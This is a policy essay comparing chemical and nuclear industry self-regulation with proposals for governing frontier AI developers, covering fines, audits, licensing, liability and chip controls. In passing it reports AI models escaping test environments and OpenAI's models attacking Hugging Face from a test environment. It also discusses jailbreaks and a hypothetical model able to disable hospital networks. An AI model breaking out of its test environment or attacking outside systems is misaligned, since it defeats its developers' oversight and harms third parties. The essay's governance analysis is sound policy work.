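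Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that affected whether a firm joined Responsible Care but should not have directly affected pollution at the plant being studied, including the characteristics of the firm's other plants. An earlier working paper by the same economists, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana may then come under the programme for reasons unrelated to its own pollution.

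On average, plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals more than three years of that decline.

The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it cut pollution in Louisiana, which may not always be true. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee under some assumptions and no significant difference under others. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

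King and Lenox suggest one way membership could have made things worse. A member accused of negligence could cite the programme as proof that it followed accepted practice. If that eased the pressure from regulators and campaigners, managers had less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

Members may have done better on accidents, which are mostly not captured in emissions data. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents separately, and other economists cite their results as evidence that self-regulation can improve members' performance. This suggests that programmes, including those for AI safeguards, should be judged separately on each danger they address.

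### What changed with outside certification

By 2002 the industry was defending the programme by pointing to changes. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a new management system had replaced the old codes, and a mandatory security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 every participant needed independent certification, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* explains. King credits his research with Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme, citing a federal report, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

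Certification makes it harder for a company to claim to follow rules it ignores. But neither pollution study can show whether certification led to cleaner plants, because their data end in 1996 and 2001. A certifier can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without confirming that pollution is falling. Illinois's AI auditors will face a similar limit when they check each company against its own framework.

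### Why nuclear utilities policed each other

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside strict standards from the government. Two months later the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The phrase describes the position of a well-run utility whose future depends on the worst-run plant in the country. After another serious accident, the public and the government might not care which company had caused it. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* likewise attributes the utilities' support for INPO to their recognition that any one company's actions affect them all. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that regulates reactors.)

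The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, describes how the system works:

1. Every two years a team of about 20 people inspects each nuclear site. About a third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection only.
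2. The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where it watches people work and tests operators in a simulator. It then takes a week or two to write and review its findings.
3. The plant must say how it will fix each problem. INPO shares useful lessons with other plants but removes the name of the site.
4. INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president reveals every grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant received a 4 must explain it on the spot.
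5. If INPO finds serious problems at a plant, it notifies the NRC, which carries out its own inspections and can order a plant to shut down.

Insurers add a level of pressure between the private meeting and the regulator. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insured the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, required access to INPO's evaluations as a condition of cover. The insurer, which would have to pay for some of the damage from an accident, could therefore see a bad report even if the owner kept it from the public.

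Confidentiality helps safety because plant staff can speak more openly about mistakes and utilities can learn from each other without giving journalists a ranking. But outsiders cannot check whether INPO grades every company by the same standard. The federal government's classified tests for AI models have the same weakness.

### Peach Bottom

The history of Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant shows what this pressure can achieve and where it can fail. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described that history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board, and Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

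INPO's inspectors found declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they found standards "unacceptably low" and gave the plant a 5, the worst grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent inspectors back early. In October 1986 the grade improved only to a 4.

The oil spill commission says that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after receiving one. The NRC had seen many of the same problems. It criticised management's defensive attitude in a June 1986 report, and its chairman met the chief executive that November, but the agency let the plant keep operating.

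Six General Electric engineers, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to improve behaviour in the control room, provided the decisive evidence. They complained to management without success, then reported the operators to the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) states that the NRC confirmed that operators had slept on duty, played video games and sometimes left the control area unattended. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987.

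INPO kept pressing the company and gave the plant another 5 that autumn. When Philadelphia Electric refused to share the interviews from its internal investigation, Pate insisted until the company let an INPO manager read them. In his letter, Pate argued that the company had punished operators but held nobody at headquarters accountable for the failure. He also asked the company to send copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

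By March 1989, with the plant still shut, the company had replaced managers from the control room up to the chief executive. About half the new managers came from outside. INPO's influence is hard to separate from that of the shutdown, but the shutdown order gave the company a strong reason to accept criticism it had resisted for years.

Peer inspection therefore worked well as an early warning at Peach Bottom but poorly as a sanction. INPO identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but the plant stopped only after insiders reported the problem and the regulator ordered it to shut down.

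| Test | Responsible Care before certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 160 firms by 1996, owning a third of chemical facilities | All 26 utilities running nuclear plants when the oil spill commission reported |
| Common standard | The same codes, with pollution targets left to each firm | The same performance objectives and grades |
| Verification | Self-assessment | Inspectors from INPO and other utilities |
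| Sanction | Expulsion, never used | Peer and insurer pressure, with the NRC behind it |

### How strong the evidence for INPO is

According to King and Lenox's summary, Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He also stressed that the nuclear power industry had few companies, that government regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", ready to punish a company that ignored its peers.

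Researchers cannot test INPO's success the way they tested Responsible Care, because the utilities joined at about the same time and left no comparable group of American non-members. The NRC's own inspections may also account for some of the improvement. INPO's methods look better designed to prevent cheating than Responsible Care's, but nobody knows how safe the plants would have been without INPO.

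Critics also doubt that a body run by established companies will judge newcomers fairly. The blogger Devanney calls INPO a monopoly controlled by big utilities that have little desire for new competition, and says it pays too little attention to cost. INPO later accepted its first advanced reactor developer, TerraPower, in July 2026, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). One admission doesn't establish whether INPO treats newcomers fairly, and smaller AI developers have a similar reason to worry about standards written by their largest rivals.

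Finance provides a cautionary example of self-regulation without a regulator behind it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let global investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a sharp fall in house prices. The oil spill commission uses this case to argue that self-policing should supplement government oversight, never replace it.

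### How far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

INPO's approach suits an industry with few leading companies, and only a handful of developers build the most capable AI models. INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*), so a body of similar size could inspect the leading AI companies often. But INPO knows whom to inspect because a nuclear company needs a licence before it can run a reactor. A little-known AI developer can approach the frontier by distilling a stronger model, and inspectors might discover it only when it releases the new model.

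AI companies also compete much harder than utilities did. An engineer who inspects another utility's reactor is unlikely to take its customers, but an OpenAI engineer inside Anthropic could learn how to build a better competing product. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* noted that oil companies raised similar concerns, about trade secrets and antitrust law, when the commission recommended INPO's approach to them. These concerns trouble regulated utilities less. Permanent inspectors could protect secrets better than staff borrowed from competitors, but the industry would lose some of the expertise and peer pressure that make INPO useful.

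AI companies' fortunes depend only partly on each other's safety records. After Anthropic's jailbreak dispute in June 2026, the government asked OpenAI to limit its next release too, and incidents at a few companies later led to reporting demands on all of them. A major catastrophe would probably bring rules for the whole industry. But after a smaller failure, customers can easily switch chatbots, so a company may gain from a rival's trouble. Even a fully shared reputation would not guarantee safer products because, as King and Lenox point out, a trade association can protect its members' image by changing public opinion instead of reducing the danger.

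Foreign competition weakens the comparison further. An American utility can pay for better safety without losing customers to Chinese reactors, which cannot sell electricity in the United States. American AI developers compete with Chinese models that can reach American customers within hours of release. Peer review can still cross borders, as it does in nuclear power. INPO and the Atlanta centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators work with plants in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and with some in China. AI developers might agree to share information about accidents in a similar way, but they have more commercial secrets to protect, and no national regulator could shut down a foreign member as the NRC could shut down Peach Bottom.

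The danger from AI is also harder to measure. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care because federal law required factories to report their toxic releases every year, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. INPO can track warning signs such as safety system failures and workers' radiation exposure. AI has no measure as settled as these, since jailbreak counts depend on the tester's methods and companies can miss incidents involving their own agents. A common record of smaller failures, such as models escaping from test environments, would give inspectors data to compare before a disaster.

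The comparison is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights. A reactor stays in one place, so INPO can return to inspect it every two years, and a regulator can order its owner to turn it off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so inspectors would have to examine it before release.

INPO's approach fits a developer's internal work much better, including tests of unreleased models. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a test environment that OpenAI controlled, and staff could have stopped the test. An experienced outside team could check whether anyone was watching such tests, how quickly they could intervene, and whether managers had acted on earlier warnings. At Peach Bottom, INPO found weak supervision years before the NRC learned that operators were asleep.

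## What enforcement would have to do

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down regardless of what its owner had promised. Among the arrangements for AI, only the EU's law combines a similar power with duties for every developer above a published threshold. The table compares the cases on the four tests.

| Case | Coverage | Common standard | Verification | Sanction |
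|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Companies that publish one | None | Mostly internal | Bad publicity, unless a law applies |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | Four closed models so far | Same attacks and pass mark | Outside testers | Bad publicity |
| Order against Fable 5 | One company | None published | Amazon's report | Loss of the whole market |
| Industry jailbreak scale | Companies that adopt it | Same scale, moving baseline | Self-grading | None |
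| Federal testing | Closed models whose developers agree | Classified benchmark | Federal officials | None |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Same four layers, details open | Auditors the companies hire | None, though the FTC might punish false claims |
| California and New York laws | Large developers, by compute and revenue | Same topics, different thresholds | Mostly company reports | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later ones in New York |
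| Illinois law | Same | Same | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated ones | Same duty, different risk levels | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and recall |
| Early Responsible Care | Trade association members | Same codes, no targets | Self-assessment | Expulsion, never used |
| INPO | All American nuclear utilities | Same objectives and grades | Visiting inspectors | Peer pressure, with a regulator behind it |

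A new penalty alone would do little for most of the voluntary schemes. If the government fined companies for critical jailbreaks, for example, each company would still decide whether its own jailbreaks were critical.

### How large a fine has to be

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that a regulator catches and fines it, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

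Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. At that rate, it takes in the equivalent of SB 53's maximum fine in about 11 minutes, though this comparison exaggerates the problem because delaying one model costs a company only part of its revenue. If skipping a safety test got a model out 30 days early, and the model added a tenth to revenue during that time, the company would gain about $386 million in revenue.

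| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Chance of a maximum fine that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes | Even certainty is too little |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million per violation | 34 minutes | Even certainty is too little |
| EU | About $1.4 billion | 11 days | 27% |

California would have to prove 387 separate violations, and win the maximum penalty for each, to take away that gain. The EU's maximum fine is high enough to deter the company, but the Commission may impose much less. A tenth of the maximum would be $141 million, and the company would come out ahead even if it was certain to pay that.

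The same EU clause is much harsher on a small firm, because the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a firm with €10 million in annual turnover, €15 million is a year and a half's revenue. Even if all its income for those 30 days depended on the early release, it would gain only about €820,000, so a 5.5% chance of the full fine would cancel the gain. But the Commission could choose a smaller fine, and a start-up that expects to fail without a launch may ignore the threat, since it can't lose more than it has.

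Companies don't act on this calculation alone. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). No law required the delay, though the company was under investigation and preparing to sell shares.

Ordering a company to withdraw a model has an advantage over a fixed fine because the penalty grows with the model's revenue. If Fable 5 brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, its 19 days offline cost about $245 million.

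### One finding at five companies

The current rules depend heavily on who makes a discovery. In a hypothetical case, testers at five developers each find, a week before release, that their company's new model can break into a typical hospital's network and disable it with almost no human help. All five models do equally well on the same test, and all five companies plan to offer them in Europe and the United States.

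Alder, Birch and Elm are large American companies above the states' compute and revenue thresholds. Cedar is an American start-up with $60 million in revenue, and it used 4 × 10^25 operations. Dogwood is a Chinese company with $200 million in revenue, and it used 8 × 10^24 operations.

| Developer | Federal testing | White House Accord | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: large, closed, signed everything | Submits the model | Auditor and board committee should hear of the finding | Must follow its own framework | Must reduce the risk |
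| Birch: large, open-weight, signed the Accord | Exempt | Same as Alder | Must follow its own framework | Must reduce the risk before publishing |
| Cedar: small, closed | Can ask to take part | Not a signatory | Below both thresholds | Must reduce the risk |
| Dogwood: foreign, open-weight | Exempt | Not a signatory | Below both thresholds | No safety duties unless the Commission designates the model |
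| Elm: large, closed, signed nothing | Declines | Not a signatory | Must follow its own framework | Must reduce the risk and justify its method |

Alder's framework classifies the finding as dangerous, so Alder delays the release and adds classifiers. Elm's framework covers only attacks on well-defended networks, which hospitals rarely have, so Elm releases on time and complies with California law. Cedar also releases, since no frontier law in the United States applies to it.

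Birch could publish its weights before its auditor finishes the report, and a warning to the board the next day would come too late. Dogwood also publishes its weights. The Commission might designate Dogwood's model later, but attackers would already have copies. Alder's delay has protected hospitals for perhaps a few days. Under the industry scale, a later jailbreak of Alder's model might even score zero for this kind of attack, because Dogwood's model does the same thing without a jailbreak.

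### What Congress and the companies propose

Several federal proposals would replace parts of this arrangement with binding duties. The table covers the proposals with the most detail about who would have to comply.

| Proposal | Coverage | Who would check | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Large frontier developers | Independent verification organisations | Commerce could suspend it in an emergency |
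| Duty of care (Senate talks) | AI developers, with no line settled | Commerce Department auditors | Under discussion, with a role for courts |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Systems capable of catastrophic harm | Government and independent experts | Audit before release |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | Models above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | No release without compliance |
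| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Developers of the most advanced models | Federal examiners inside the company | Not specified |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Court order |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger House draft that placed its main duties on companies with a frontier model and at least $500 million in revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that this would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. It would not cover Cedar, Dogwood or, based on its 2025 revenue, Z.ai.

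Anthropic's draft has a better financial test than SB 53. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would apply to a developer of very large models if its yearly income from AI exceeded $500 million or its spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. The spending test would cover a start-up that had raised billions but sold almost nothing, whereas SB 53 would not. It still wouldn't cover a cheap model with dangerous abilities. Only Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which starts from what a system can do, looks likely to cover Cedar.

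*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which appeared in November, names no author, so its political weight is hard to judge. But its proposals are among the most specific.

Anthropic's position has become stricter since it shared its draft, which would have let the government stop a model only for a near-term risk of disaster. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a broader law based on five principles. According to Mynavi News, he wants authorities to be able to stop training and internal use as well as release, including when a model's safeguards don't match its abilities. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of that wait on its own.

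In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments for binding rules that would make developers, hosting services, businesses that deploy models and even users secure the systems they control. But Pielemeier and colleagues point out that OpenAI's policy agenda doesn't say whether CAISI should be able to stop a release, and that Meta's main policy statement doesn't mention external audits.

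Passing any of this will be difficult. President Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026), and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

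Supporters also disagree about state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for one federal statute that overrides them. Amodei now wants federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, although Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state rules.

### A minimum that companies don't write

A statutory minimum would cover Elm, whose only legal mistake was to write a lenient framework. In a September letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition including FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. Cantwell would give that job to the standards agency NIST, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The hazard levels in the unsigned November framework would serve the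 same purpose.

Senate negotiators have discussed a looser rule, a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The duty would apply to both closed and open models and wouldn't need rewriting whenever attackers found a new technique. But Reuters couldn't establish what would count as reasonable, and two judges might well disagree about whether Elm's hospital test was serious enough to delay a release. Published hazard levels would make the duty more specific, and its general wording would still cover dangers the levels had missed.

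A minimum standard can apply to a foreign developer that sells in the United States, but it can't make Dogwood delay a download hosted outside the country. For open-weight models generally, the standard would have to apply before release, to versions without refusal training.

### Who inspects, and who pays them

Auditors help deter violations by making detection more likely, but they need a legal right to see what the company would prefer to hide. Cantwell's proposal would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go further and make companies hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

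How evaluators are paid is the harder problem. Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its own evaluator if the payment doesn't affect the evaluator's independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. That condition is hard to check. An evaluator who finds an "imminent" risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, and the report may stop a client's biggest launch of the year. Other developers will take that into account when they choose their own evaluators.

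Anthropic's idea of assigning assessors at random would remove much of that pressure, but it needs enough assessors to choose from. If three firms were qualified and two had recently worked for the developer, only one would be eligible. The government could also collect the fees and pay the assessors itself, which would work even if few firms were qualified.

An INPO inspection takes about 20 people five or six weeks. At the same effort per audit, auditing ten AI developers once a year would take about 25 full-time staff. Also auditing four models a year at each company would bring the total to about 120. A staff of that size is manageable, but many of the people who know how to break a frontier model's safeguards work for the developers. Others work for small organisations that test models under contract, so they may also have conflicts of interest.

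Google wants established audit firms to do the work. Pielemeier and colleagues say these firms would initially check whether a company had followed its own process. The firms have plenty of staff, and this kind of audit needs less specialised knowledge. But it would also give Elm a clean report. It would be better for ordinary auditors to check records and decisions, and for the scarce experts to concentrate on attacking the models.

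Public bodies would need more money to compete for those experts. The House draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend twice that on embedded evaluation.

Examiners based inside a company could catch problems that a yearly audit misses. The November framework compares them with the federal supervisors who oversee large banks and the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. At Birch, an examiner could raise concerns before the weights left the company. The framework doesn't clearly say what would happen if an ordinary commercial developer ignored an examiner, because it discusses penalties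 under the heading of defence AI.

Audits and embedded examiners work best on developers with offices in the enforcing country. They can cover open-weight models before publication. A foreign developer might accept them in exchange for access to a large market, but one that only posts model files online has little reason to.

### Permission, and the power to stop a model

Licensing avoids much of the deterrence problem because a company can't legally earn anything from a model until it has permission. The bill closest to a licensing system is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to take part in Energy Department testing before deployment, with daily fines for violations. Daily fines make sense because the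 gain from an illegal release also grows by the day.

The bill's weakness is its compute threshold, which would exclude both Cedar and Dogwood. The energy secretary could change the definition only if Congress approved, and training methods that need less compute could make the threshold obsolete well before then. Microsoft proposed in 2023 to license data centres used for training as well as models. This would give officials an earlier warning, but it would still depend on where a developer trained.

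Countries can also make safety duties a condition of doing business. Australia announced in November that it would pass a law covering every frontier company that wants to operate there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the planned duties, including independent evaluation and rapid incident reports, with a new regulator to enforce them. The government hasn't yet set thresholds or penalties. Such a law applies to foreign companies that want Australian customers, but a developer could decide to stay out of a fairly small market rather than comply.

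Even without licensing, an emergency power would help if it came with a fair procedure. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control.

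By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that led to Fable's suspension would probably not have met that test, so the company has an obvious interest in how the test is worded. Review by a judge would still help protect against officials who treat rivals differently, because the government would have to show its evidence to someone outside the administration. For a fast-moving danger, a short emergency order followed by a hearing within days would be safer than waiting for a ruling.

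None of these powers works on downloaded weights. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Birch could shut down its own service but not the copies other people hold. A strict reading of the Act would therefore ban open release, and a loose one would leave most copies outside the law.

### Liability and insurance

People can sue developers that no threshold covers, and the penalty grows with the harm. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March would let people sue developers for negligence and, in some cases, without proof of fault (strict liability). Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that a business that substantially modifies a model it deploys would also count as a developer.

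This rule could work fairly well for open-weight models used in ordinary commerce. If an American software company retrained Dogwood's model and its product damaged a hospital's network, the hospital could sue that company without having to find Dogwood. The rule would help much less against a criminal who ran the model privately. Two other bills, the CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act, would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents.

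Liability deters a developer less when it couldn't pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance would put an insurer's money at risk too. If an insurer offered $1 billion of cover and saw a 1% yearly chance of paying all of it, the premium would have to be at least $10 million a year. An audit that convinced the insurer the chance was only 0.5% could save the developer $5 million a year. The nuclear insurer's demand to see INPO's reports suggests that insurers can make good use of inspections.

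AI insurers, though, have almost no record of catastrophic losses on which to base prices. They might set premiums by guesswork or exclude the worst cases, leaving those risks with whoever bears them now. The law would also need a way to stop companies from selling uninsured models. None of the federal proposals in the table appears to require insurance, and a requirement wouldn't bind a foreign developer with no business in the country.

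Legislators should also decide whether obeying the safety rules protects a company in court. Amodei thinks a developer that obeys them should still pay for harm caused by its carelessness. That would give companies a reason to deal with dangers the rules had missed. Google and others may prefer more certainty, but full protection would make any mistake in the minimum standard much more harmful to the public.

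### Government contracts

A government can refuse to buy a model that hasn't passed a safety test, without waiting for a new law on private sales. The November framework would require documented risk assessments and independent testing before defence agencies deployed AI in high-risk missions. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and could face civil liability for concealing them.

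Purchasing rules can exclude foreign models, and they can cover open-weight models because an agency can specify which tested version a contractor runs. But a developer can avoid the rules by not selling to the government, which may cost the largest companies little. According to the framework, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing in commercial AI quickly. That is about a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue at its May rate, but even a small part of it could be most of Cedar's income for the year.

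Agencies can also misuse their purchasing power. The Pentagon had already cut off Anthropic after a dispute about surveillance and weapons, so companies would need published tests and a right of appeal before they could trust that a purchasing rule was about safety.

### Chips and cloud services

Almost every developer needs advanced chips, either its own or a cloud provider's, so suppliers can find developers that regulators haven't heard of. Microsoft has argued that cloud companies should have to know their customers, and that governments should receive advance notice of large training runs. Under such rules, officials could learn about Cedar's model weeks before its release.

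A rule for cloud companies could also require classifiers and monitoring on the open-weight models they host. Large developers that own their data centres would be harder to supervise this way. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also be policing competitors, so a regulator should set the conditions to stop cloud companies from using safety as an excuse to turn rivals away.

Control over chip exports gives the US government its strongest influence over Chinese developers. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. Alibaba publishes powerful open-weight models and had no safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it. The government could have made testing before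 release a condition of those licences, which would have applied to Alibaba even if American safety laws never do.

Conditions like these depend on knowing where the chips are. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify the chips' location. But developers can still use Chinese chips, stockpiles or smuggled hardware, and distillation reduces how many chips they need.

Congress may leave little room to offer China chips in exchange for safety testing. According to Lau and colleagues, a revised bill called the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently bar China from buying the best chips or using them remotely. A total ban might slow Chinese developers for longer, but the United States would have fewer chips to bargain with.
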